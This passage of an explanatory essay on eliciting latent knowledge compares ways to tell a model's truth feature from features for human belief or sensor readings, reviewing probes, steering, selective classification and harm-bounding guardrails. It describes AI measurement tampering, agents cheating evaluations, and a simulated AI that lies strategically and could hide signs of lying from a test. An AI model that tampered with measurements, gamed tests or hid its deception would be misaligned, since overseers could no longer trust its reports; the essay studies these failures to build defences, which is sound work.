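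This result is also about a model's outputs, and the study didn't compare its method with CCS on this task, so we don't know whether a linear probe could recover the author's gender from the activations without labels. On the three tasks where the study did compare them, CCS did much worse. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, CCS scored 63.0 percent and the new method 90.9. The blog collection also dates from 2006 and researchers have used it widely, so some of it may have been in the model's training data.

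None of these studies fixed a list of candidate features in advance and then scored them against later outcomes. Researchers could easily try this with the pairs of research ideas. They could take an open model whose training ended before June 2024, find its candidate features, record each feature's predictions on the test pairs, and then compare those predictions with the published results. They would also need a feature that represents what experts expect, or at least the experts' own predictions, to see whether any candidate did better.

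### What the instruments will show

An outcome becomes a label only when someone observes it. Metaculus used figures from a US government website to settle a question about the average price of gasoline in April 2026 at $4.103 per gallon. Forecasters prefer such questions because their answers are hard to dispute. But a feature that tracks what the website will show would match the recorded answer even if drivers paid a different price.

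The argument about labelers who make mistakes also applies to instruments. No number of observations can favor a feature for truth over a feature for "what the instruments will show", and a few errors in the record would count against the truth feature. A second, independent instrument can expose errors in the first, but a feature for what both instruments will show together would remain as an alternative to truth.

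This hardly matters for most questions, since good instruments are usually right. It matters much more if the model being examined, or another AI system, can affect the instruments, as in the imaginary case of the stolen diamond and the photograph in front of the camera.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into experiments. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. One of the paper's four datasets recreates the vault in short computer programs. A list initially contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" then make changes. Three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed description of what is left. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock that is just as hard passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other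 two checks pass.

The researchers call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements pass and the diamond is still there. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10 percent were fake positives and 40 percent were real positives. A detector could use the measurements from both sets, but not the diamond's actual location in the untrusted programs. It had to score real positives higher than fake ones.

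This experiment is a small-scale version of the choice between a feature that tracks the truth and one that tracks the instruments' readings. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, so its activations were certain to contain a direction for "all the measurements will pass". On the trusted programs, that direction matches the truth.

Two of their methods show how evidence from inside the model might separate them. Failed tampering often leaves measurements that contradict each other, so the first method trains a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also detect successful tampering. The second method removes the difference between the average activations of cases where all the measurements pass and cases where at least one fails, then trains a new probe on the trusted set, in the hope that what is left indicates whether the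 diamond is there.

On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the correct answers. On stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, the probe for botched tampering did best but still fell far short of the one trained on the correct answers. The botched-tampering probe also helped on a dataset of edited texts. On programs that could pass their tests and still be wrong, no method did significantly better than the simple baselines.

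The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4's answers were used as the truth for the stories and edited texts. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so no system had been trained to avoid detection. Such training would probably weaken the botched-tampering method most, since a system that tampers only when it is sure to succeed leaves no contradictions to learn from.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on activations and other features from trusted prompts to flag cases unlike the trusted ones. But an honest solution to a new problem may also look unusual.

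Tampering already happens in practice. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluation cheating, which it describes as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure, is already a problem for people who test AI agents. Evaluators who catch an agent cheating have a useful label, because they know that the agent passed the test but failed the task. They can also create such cases by secretly replacing a sensor. If the model has enough information to detect the switch, the truth feature will then be right and a feature that follows the sensor will be wrong. These labels can rule out a feature that tracks that sensor, but not one that tracks what the evaluators' own inspection would find.

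### Claims that never resolve

Some claims never resolve. A conditional forecast, such as whether a stock market crash would follow if one party won an election, resolves only if that party wins. If it loses, the claim becomes a counterfactual whose answer nobody can observe. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Success on questions that resolve may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on the rest.

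Even when a prediction's condition comes true, the outcome may still not show what caused it. If a party wins because the economy is already weak, and the economy stays weak, that doesn't show that the party caused the weakness. A randomized experiment can measure a policy's average effect, but not what would have happened to a particular person without the policy.

Games allow a more complete test. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on as many times as they like. This gives them trusted labels for counterfactual claims about the game. A truth candidate that failed on these claims would be a poor choice for real counterfactuals, but one that passed could still track human opinion instead of truth on questions about real history.

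Other claims have an answer that nobody will measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether a project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The forecaster's output was a 7 percent chance, with a note that success might be impossible to verify because the country doesn't routinely track colds across its population. Still other claims, such as those about 2076, may eventually resolve, but too late to help choose a feature now.

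Hidden intentions are even harder to check. A person who plans to break a promise but never gets the chance behaves like one who meant to keep it. A diary or later confession could record the plan, but the person may have lied there too.

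## Choosing by tests on the model itself

When no record or later event can supply a label, people can still look for evidence inside the model. Burns sketched two such tests, one based on how confident each feature's predictions are on very hard questions and one based on signs of deliberate lying. Researchers can also alter a feature in the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

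### Confidence where people have no idea

Burns imagined a search that has returned only the truth feature and the human-belief feature. On a question that the model can answer but no person can, the human-belief feature should be near 0.5, because people would have no idea. The truth feature should be near 0 or 1. Someone could compare the two features on many such questions and keep the one whose values are generally closer to 0 or 1.

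This assumes that people are unsure about whatever they don't know, but they often hold firm but wrong opinions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. A feature that tracks popular belief should give confident scores on many of them.

Suppose a feature gives an answer probability p, and we measure its confidence as |2p − 1|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Of 100 hard questions, people have firm opinions on 70 and no idea about the other 30. The human-belief feature gives 0.9 to the popular answer on those 70 questions and 0.5 on the rest, so its average confidence is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. A cautious truth feature that gives 0.7 to the right answer every time has a confidence of 0.4. The test picks the human-belief feature, even if people are wrong on all 70 questions. If the truth feature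 gave 0.95 instead, its confidence would be 0.9 and the test would pick it. The test therefore works when the model is much more confident than people are.

Informed human belief is a harder rival to rule out, because experts have opinions on many questions that nobody has settled. Many of them believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, though it remains unproven. One remedy is to ask experts beforehand and keep only the questions on which they say they have no idea. Nobody needs to know the answers, because the experts' replies are used only as evidence of what people believe. On these questions, both popular and informed belief should be near 50 percent. However, a feature that tracks an overconfident pundit, or something unrelated to truth, could still assign probabilities far from 50 percent, and people would need ordinary labels to rule it out.

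CCS already rewards confidence, and Schouten and Bloem point out that its confidence loss keeps falling as the probe's scores grow. Scaling up the probe's weights is enough to lower this loss. Tripling the weights, for example, turns an output of 0.70 into 0.93 without changing any answers. Researchers should therefore rescale every candidate on the same easy questions, and run the test on questions they did not use to fit the probes.

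Even then, a probe's confidence doesn't show that the model has learned whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary true-or-false probes often classified these statements confidently, even though the researchers had added a step that let the probes answer "neither" when unsure. The models could not have learned where Staakess is, although a claim about a nonexistent city is arguably false, which would make some of these classifications correct.

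Invented names are therefore a useful control. If a candidate's scores are as confident for statements about Staakess as for unsolved problems, its confidence on the unsolved problems can't be used as evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got better results by training separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a single score between 0 and 1 may not distinguish uncertainty in the model from the probe's failure to classify a statement.

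### Signs of a deliberate lie

Confidence can't distinguish the truth feature from every rival. A model might also represent what a misaligned AI system would say, and that system could know as much as the model does and lie only when lying helps it. Burns supposed that people have found both this feature and the truth feature but don't know which is which. The simulated system lies exactly where the two features disagree. He conjectured that it has to choose deliberately when to lie, which representing the truth doesn't require, so the activations that produce its answers should contain signs of when it is lying.

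In practice, the test could run as follows:

1. Find the questions on which candidates A and B disagree.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions as speaker A and record its activations, then do the same for speaker B.
3. For each speaker, train a probe on the activations to predict which questions the two disagree on.
4. Treat the speaker with the more accurate probe as the liar.

Creating the two speakers is the hardest step. The search reads both features from the same activation vector, and a probe on that vector predicts the disagreements equally well whichever feature corresponds to the lying speaker. The test needs separate activations for each speaker, and Burns did not explain how to turn a direction into a speaker. Prompting or steering the model might work, but either could add signals of its own. For example, a prompt that tells the model to be deceptive would make the two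 sets of activations differ even if the model did not represent individual lies.

Models seem to represent some lies as they tell them. Ying and colleagues trained probes on lies that models told to agree with a user, and the probes detected new lies of this kind with a score above 0.95. But the probes may have detected only a conflict between the user's answer and the one the model had computed. An honest model would represent that conflict too, so its activations could predict the disagreements just as well.

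Burns also assumed that the simulated system would not know about the test, since a system that knew about it might hide the signs. The test doesn't help rule out the human-belief feature. People who are sincerely wrong don't know it, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of them to keep track of their errors.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

Intervention addresses a different question, whether the model uses a feature at all. Researchers alter the activations while the model processes a text, then let the later layers continue from the altered state. They can shift an activation vector h along a direction d of length 1, or erase the direction by setting the vector's position along it to the average:

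shift: h′ = h + αd

erase: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Here α is the size of the push and μ is the average activation vector. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used both operations to study how a model selects its output language, and repeated the pushes along random directions of the same length. This control matters because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends paraphrases that preserve the fact and matched statements with reversed labels.

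Even if erasing a direction changes nothing, the model may have been using it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes components of GPT-2 that became active only after researchers disabled the components that normally did the same job. A model whose truth direction is erased in one layer might likewise recover the information in the next.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced a convenient scale for the effect of a shift. They gave LLaMA-2 models statements about what Spanish words mean and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They scaled each probe's direction so that, by the probe's own scoring, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They then added it to the activations for false statements and calculated the normalized indirect effect:

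NIE = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.3. The NIE is (0.3 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.7. A value of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The same calculation works in reverse for true statements.

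The table shows some of their results. "Mean difference" is the direction that Roger removed in his experiment, and "logistic regression" is a standard supervised probe. The directions in the last two rows were found without true or false statements, and separate text with a likely last word from text with an unlikely one.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
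|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

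The truth directions had large effects, but so did the mean difference for likely text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the likely-text direction scored 0.70 at making false statements look true, while a mean difference trained on true and false comparisons of numbers scored 0.26. Someone choosing between them by this measure would have picked the likely-text direction, even though probes for likely text classified statements worse than chance wherever true statements were improbable. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely-text direction had a large effect because truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95) on the Spanish statements. They also acknowledge that they can't use their uncontroversial statements to separate truth from common belief.

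Li and colleagues worked with misconceptions instead, and measured what the model wrote. They found the parts of each layer where a probe could best tell true answers from false ones, then pushed those parts towards "true" at every word. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be truthful by always declining to comment. For Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, the score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which depends on the answer the model gives the highest probability, rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent.

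The choice of direction mattered here too. The base model LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent without a push, 31.2 when pushed along a random direction, 33.4 along the CCS direction, 34.8 along the supervised probe's weights and 42.3 along the mean difference. CCS beat a random direction by only 2.2 points, even though the researchers used labels to orient it.

### Why the best probe can be a poor lever

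A probe can classify well by using one feature to cancel out another, and this changes its direction. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers that depend on its truth and its tone:

| Statement | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and cheerful | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| True and gloomy | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| False and cheerful | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| False and gloomy | −3 | −2 | −1 |

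The best probe, with direction (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first. This removes tone and classifies every statement correctly, whereas the sign of the first number alone is right only half the time. But to turn a false statement into a true one with the same tone, the first number must rise by 2 while the second stays the same, so the right direction to push in is (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction instead moves the false, cheerful statement from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The probe now classifies it as true, but it is also less cheerful, and no real statement lies at that point.

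Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three instruction-trained models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from a probe that corrects for other variation to the plain mean difference. They pushed the models along these directions, sizing each push to cause the same disruption on unrelated sentences. The best probes for truth and sentiment scored 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. But pushing along the best truth probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as much as pushing along the mean difference.

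An intervention test that uses the probe's weights could therefore reject the truth feature just because its probe is a poor lever. Sadeghi and Becker give a relation that helps to avoid this. Under suitable assumptions, multiplying the covariance matrix of the activations by the weights of the best probe gives the mean-difference direction. For the two numbers in the table, this is

Σw = (5 × 1 − 4 × 1, 4 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (1, 0)

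which is exactly the right direction to push in. The calculation needs no labels beyond those used to find the probe, and a CCS probe uses none.

However, this causes trouble when two candidates nearly always agree. Suppose truth and human belief have perpendicular directions t and b of equal strength, and are correlated at 0.96 on ordinary questions. The calculation then gives t + 0.96b for truth and b + 0.96t for human belief. Their cosine similarity is 0.999, so pushing along either has almost the same effect, and the test can't choose between them. If people instead use inputs on which the candidates disagree half the time, the correlation is zero and the calculation gives t and b separately. Inputs on which the candidates disagree are therefore useful even when nobody can label them.

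### What recent interventions have found

Results from 2025 and 2026 differ on how strongly truth directions affect answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations just before the word that makes a statement true or false, such as the country in a statement about where a city is. They compared the effect on the correct word with that on a random word, so a push that made every word more or less likely would not count. Averaged over 16 models and three datasets, the effect was 0.439 for their own "true" direction and 0.155 for the mean difference, in units of the variation that their statistical model left unexplained. These numbers are not comparable with the NIE.

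The mean difference came last here, although it was well ahead in the two 2023 studies, possibly because Marks and Tegmark intervened after the statement was complete and asked for a verdict, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened earlier and measured the next word. A direction based on the method of Bürger and colleagues reached 0.411, almost as high as the best, although its probe classified statements less well and transferred poorly to new topics. Its large effect, like that of Marks and Tegmark's plausibility direction, did not mean that the probe tracked truth.

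In other studies, steering gave anything from nearly complete control to none. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth directions switched a model's True or False label in almost all cases, except in most tests on Qwen. It tried different layers and steering strengths to find those that switched the most labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a direction for correct answers using 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. It reported a specific effect of at least four percentage points in each of six models, but judged answers by counting the words they shared with correct and incorrect reference answers.

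By contrast, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing along a refusal direction made small models refuse, but pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. The few answers that changed were mostly borderline. Pushing forwards or backwards had the same effect, which looks more like disruption than added knowledge. Jayabahu could read a secret bit perfectly from a model trained to lie about it, yet small pushes along the same direction had no effect in two versions of the experiment. In at least one of them, the model never told a rival the truth even without a push, so the test could have detected only an increase in truth-telling.

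Results from one model may also not hold in another. When Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between their three models, truth and sentiment probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. The translated mean differences had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own mean differences.

### The objection from imitation

Even if all these technical problems were solved, an intervention would show which feature produces the model's answers, and that feature may represent what people would write rather than what is true. On questions that people get wrong, a model trained to predict human text will usually predict the wrong answer, even if it also represents the right one. Training on human ratings can make this worse.

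Suppose a model from early 2026 has worked out that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but answers "true" when asked about it because nearly every paper assumed so. Pushing along the human-belief direction might have an NIE of 0.9 on the answer, while pushing along the truth direction might have an NIE of 0.1. A rule that keeps the feature with the larger effect would then keep human belief instead of truth.

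TruthfulQA provides a mild case of this. In LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between how well a probe could identify true answers and how often the model gave them. So the feature the probe found probably wasn't what produced the model's usual answers. Pushing the model's activations along that feature's direction improved the answers by giving the feature an influence it didn't normally have. But well-informed people know the right answers to TruthfulQA, so pushing along a direction for informed human belief could have improved the model's answers just as much.

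One reply is that truth must have some effect on a model's text, or training would not have produced the feature. Ravfogel and colleagues' miniature-world experiment supports this, but its model only had to predict the rest of the same text. The experiment shows why a truth-like feature might affect a model's answers, but not that it would affect them more than human belief would where truth and human belief differ.

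Choosing the feature with the smallest effect would not work either. Many directions have no effect because the model doesn't use them.

### Effects on actions instead of answers

A better test might measure what a feature does to plans, predictions or actions whose success depends on the facts. Suppose engineers believe that alloy A is stronger, while the model has worked out that alloy B is. When the model predicts what engineers will say in a survey, it should use the human-belief feature. When it chooses an alloy for a bridge that has to stay up, it should use the truth feature. We would then expect this pattern:

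| Task | Effect of changing the truth feature | Effect of changing the human-belief feature |
|---|---|---|
| Predict engineers' answers to a survey | small | large |
| Choose the alloy for the bridge | large | small |

This comparison is more informative than a single effect on answers. A direction that merely disrupts the model should affect both tasks, and one that the model doesn't use should affect neither. The test doesn't require knowing which alloy is stronger, because it measures only whether the model's choice changes.

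The imitation problem can return because people act on their beliefs, so a model that learned to write plans by imitating people may also choose alloy A. We can expect the model to rely on truth only if its training rewarded plans that worked. Even then, the reward depends on what the developers measured. If they used sensors or human inspectors to judge whether training bridges passed, the model's choices could depend on a feature for "what the inspection will show". A plan can also depend on both the truth and what people believe, as when the model has to persuade a committee of engineers to buy the alloy.

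None of the interventions above compared truth and human belief on tasks like these, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Sadeghi and Becker come closest with an experiment on abstaining, which makes sense only when the model doesn't know the answer. They asked 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and took the model's most likely answer and five random samples for each question. They then pushed the model along a direction for "unknown", calculated from the difference between questions it never got right in these six attempts and questions it got right at least once.

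The push raised abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, while an equally disruptive random push raised them by 1 to 9 points. On questions where the models had given the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples, the push raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 points. The direction therefore affects what a model does when it is unsure but has little effect on confident errors, which matter most for separating truth from firmly held human belief.

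The experiment is also partly circular. Abstentions made up 68 to 92 percent of the questions without a correct answer, so the direction may represent "about to abstain" more than "doesn't know". Sadeghi and Becker cite a 2026 paper by Kumaran and colleagues, *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*. But confidence in an answer is different from the truth of a claim, and a model can be confident about what people believe.

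Researchers could try the full comparison on chess endings that computers have solved and grandmasters often misjudge. They would take a model trained to win games and find its features for "this position is won" and "experts would call this position won". They would then change each feature while the model chose a move and while it predicted a commentator's verdict. Since the right answers are known for these endings, the researchers could measure how often the test picks the truth feature before they rely on it elsewhere. If it picked correctly between two candidates in eight of ten trials, the odds that it was right about a new pair would be about 4 to 1, provided that the new case resembled the trials.

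## Flagging disagreement instead of choosing

If tests on the model favor one candidate by 4 to 1, anyone who picks it still has a one in five chance of picking the wrong feature. Instead of picking one, people can keep every candidate that the evidence hasn't ruled out, accept an answer only when all the candidates give it, and flag every other question.

Suppose eight candidates are left and one of them is the truth feature. If all eight give "yes", the truth feature does too, so the answer matches what the model represents as true, and nobody needs to find out which of the eight is the truth feature. This guarantee holds only if the truth feature is among the eight.

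### The theory of answering only when sure

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out the theory. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier f and a selection function g. It answers a question x when g(x) is 1 and declines when g(x) is 0. Two numbers describe its performance:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

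risk = wrong answers / questions answered

A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 8 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 percent and a risk of 1 percent.

El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that every label is correct and that one of the candidates is the correct classifier. The candidates that match every label form the "version space". Their strategy answers only where the whole version space agrees. Those answers are never wrong, because the correct classifier is always in the version space.

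No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more questions. Suppose one did, and answered "yes" where some surviving candidate gives "no". The labels don't exclude the possibility that this candidate is the correct one, so the strategy might be wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the resulting limit:

best coverage = 1 − P(at least two surviving candidates disagree)

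This guarantee of zero risk doesn't depend on where the labels came from. Even if people label only questions they find easy, unanimous answers to much harder questions will still match the truth feature. Choosing a single candidate doesn't give this guarantee. But coverage will probably be much lower on the harder questions, since the candidates disagree on them more often.

A real truth probe will make some errors. If it misreads the truth feature on 2 percent of questions, a unanimous answer can contradict the feature only on those questions, so the risk is at most 2 percent divided by the coverage. At 65 percent coverage, that is about 3.1 percent.

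El-Yaniv and Wiener also point out that the best selection function differs from the usual practice of declining to answer when a classifier's own score is uncertain. That practice would work badly for truth probes, because in experiments by Canavan and colleagues the probes' scores were often as confident for political opinions as for arithmetic.

### What unanimity costs

Suppose each of the seven rivals differs from truth on 5 percent of inputs. If they all differ on the same inputs, unanimity covers 95 percent of inputs. If their differences never overlap, at least one rival differs on 7 × 5 = 35 percent of inputs, and unanimity covers the other 65 percent. If the differences are independent, unanimity covers 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. The table extends this to other numbers of rivals.

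| Rivals, each differing from truth on 5% of inputs | Coverage if all differ on the same inputs | Coverage if differences are independent | Coverage with the least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 0% |

Requiring all the features to agree can block every answer when twenty quite accurate features make different mistakes. Extra copies of one feature do little harm because they make the same mistakes. If a search returned features for the beliefs of hundreds of simulated speakers, as some critics of Burns's proposal expect, the requirement could be useless.

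A long list is much less of a problem for choosing, where going from 8 candidates to 1,024 only doubles the number of random labels needed. For unanimity among N candidates after m random labels, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Under this bound, guaranteeing 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence takes 171 labels for 8 candidates and about 14,300 for 1,024. In the worst case, the dependence on the number of candidates can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Labels quickly eliminate candidates that are often wrong, but a thousand candidates that each fail on a different rare topic can remain after many labels and together block many answers.

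Keeping every linear probe that fits the labels would be worse still. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the coverage of linear classifiers is zero no matter how many labels people collect. They also give a practical test for whether to answer a new question. They add the question to the labeled set as a "yes", then as a "no", and check each time whether some linear classifier still fits every label. If one does both times, they decline to answer. With 100 labels and 4,096 weights, some classifier will almost always fit both ways, so the test would flag nearly every new question. Flagging disagreement, like choosing, therefore needs a search that first produces a short list.

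A single bad candidate can also ruin coverage. A candidate that answers at random halves it, and one that always gives the opposite of the truth reduces it to zero. Each direction therefore needs its orientation bit before it is added to the list. A worse candidate matches the truth on every question people can check and reverses it on all the others. No trusted label could remove it, and it would block every answer people wanted from the model.

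A search would return such a candidate only if the model represented it. Restricting how candidates behave can also exclude some arbitrary patterns. For example, *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses a version space of Lipschitz-consistent functions, whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes.

### Trading the guarantee for coverage

People could instead weight the candidates by plausibility and accept an answer when candidates with most of the weight agree on it. If eight candidates have equal weight and the rule allows one to disagree, the seven rivals whose mistakes never overlap no longer prevent an answer, because at most one of them is wrong on any question. Coverage rises from 65 to 100 percent, and every answer is still correct.

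But suppose all seven rivals track some version of human belief. Where people are wrong, only the truth feature will disagree, and the rule will accept the human answer. If each candidate is equally likely to be the truth feature, a particular feature that disagrees alone has only a one in eight chance of being right. Yet if it is the truth feature, the rule will be wrong on every question where it alone disagrees, and those questions matter most.

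Weights based on labels don't solve this, because labels on questions people can check may leave all eight candidates with equal weight. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a strategy that can be adjusted from answering only when all candidates agree to answering every question. Answering more questions makes sense when occasional errors are tolerable, but not when one deception might cause all the errors.

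### Learning from each "I don't know"

Flagging can be temporary if someone supplies the right answer each time. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define KWIK learning, in which a learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know". An adversary may pick the questions, and one inaccurate answer counts as failure. The learner observes the right answer after each "I don't know", and the aim is to limit how often it gives that output.

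The simplest method for a finite list of candidates works like this:

1. Collect the answers of all the remaining candidates.
2. If they agree, give that answer.
3. If they don't, output "I don't know", observe the right answer and discard every candidate that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one candidate, so there can be at most N − 1 such responses with N candidates. Eight candidates would need at most seven trusted answers, in whatever order the questions come.

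Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. The owner sees who is in the bar each night and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 observations. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group of patrons could take 1,024 observations.

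If a trusted answer contradicts all the remaining candidates, the list becomes empty, which shows that the truth feature was never on it. But the learner can detect this only if it gets a label, and it doesn't get one when the candidates all agree.

Noisy answers make learning slower. By the bound in the KWIK paper, 185 flips are enough to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. If the learner could see the probability itself, one observation would be enough.

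### Who answers the flagged questions

KWIK learning stops working when nobody can supply the right answer, because no candidate is eliminated and similar questions keep producing the same disagreement.

Sending the flagged questions to a person doesn't help if the person can only guess. Suppose the surviving candidates include the human-belief feature, and it accurately tracks what the people answering these questions believe. Every unanimous answer then matches their beliefs, and they settle the flagged questions according to those same beliefs. The procedure therefore gives the human answer to every question and never corrects a mistaken belief, even if the model represents the correct answer. People learn only that their beliefs about the flagged questions may be wrong.

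Ignoring candidates that are near 50 percent could recover some answers, but it would lose the guarantee, because the truth feature may be among those ignored. On an obscure fact, such as whether Tórshavn is farther north than Trondheim, the human-belief feature would no longer block a confident answer from the truth feature. But nobody knows which candidate is which, and if the truth feature is the uncertain one, the accepted answer comes entirely from the other candidates.

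Flagging disagreement is most valuable when there is a safe default. In the guarded vault example, suppose the predicted footage looks fine for 1,000 plans, but the model represents the diamond as stolen in 10 of them. The human-belief feature classifies all 1,000 plans as safe, and the truth feature classifies 990 as safe. If people carry out only the plans that both features classify as safe, they avoid all 10 thefts without learning which feature is truth, and they reject only the 10 bad plans. If they also required agreement from seven other candidate features, each of which classified a separate set of 50 plans as unsafe, they would reject up to 350 more.

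A doctor deciding how to treat a patient today has no such default, because giving no treatment is also a decision. For questions that can wait, people can record both answers and look for an experiment or later event that would settle them. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) makes the related point that a selective classifier can be used to choose which labels a learning system requests.

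### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar rule to actions. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm, it may overlook a warning from that member, whereas the highest estimate is always at least as high as that member's.

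Real theories differ in plausibility, so the method calculates each theory's posterior probability, which combines its initial plausibility with how well it predicted the data. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, then keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps is the bound. Here is an invented example:

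| Theory | Posterior probability | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 20% |
| C | 0.10 | 90% |

The weighted average is 15.6 percent. With α at 0.2, the method keeps A and B and drops C, because 0.10 is less than 0.2 × 1. The bound is then 20 percent. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three and the bound rises to 90 percent.

If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true theory's estimate. For eight theories that start out equally probable, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.00625. The result assumes that the true theory starts with a probability above zero and that someone can calculate the posterior probabilities, which is usually impractical for realistic theories.

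Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated gambling game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α near 0, the rule rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, explosions were common. At values in between, the rule performed much like the simple weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer, so its protection came mostly from settings too cautious to be useful.

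The rule's treatment of unreliable records is more encouraging. Suppose one theory is about when harm occurs and another is about when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, the zero-bit argument applies, so the data can't decide between the theories. With a small enough α, the cautious rule will probably keep both, and if the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper. It has to block that attempt, because successful tampering would produce false records that count as evidence against the true theory.

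The paper leaves several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose harm the estimates miss. The second problem would affect truth probes too. If a planner searches millions of plans for one that every probe classifies as safe, it may find one on which the truth probe is wrong.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a predictor that could serve as such a guardrail. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that people can ask about X itself instead of what a person would write about it. This would give truth and human belief different names from the start. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the probability of harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system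 withholds the answer and can switch to a safe fallback. This guardrail uses the predictor's own probability, not that of the most pessimistic plausible theory.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It assumes that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors, and the bound is useful only if they are rare to begin with. The paper specifies requirements for sorting text into the two forms but doesn't provide a complete algorithm. It also acknowledges that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved, because a model might have beliefs that it can't express in sentences.

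### Keeping rival readings of a goal

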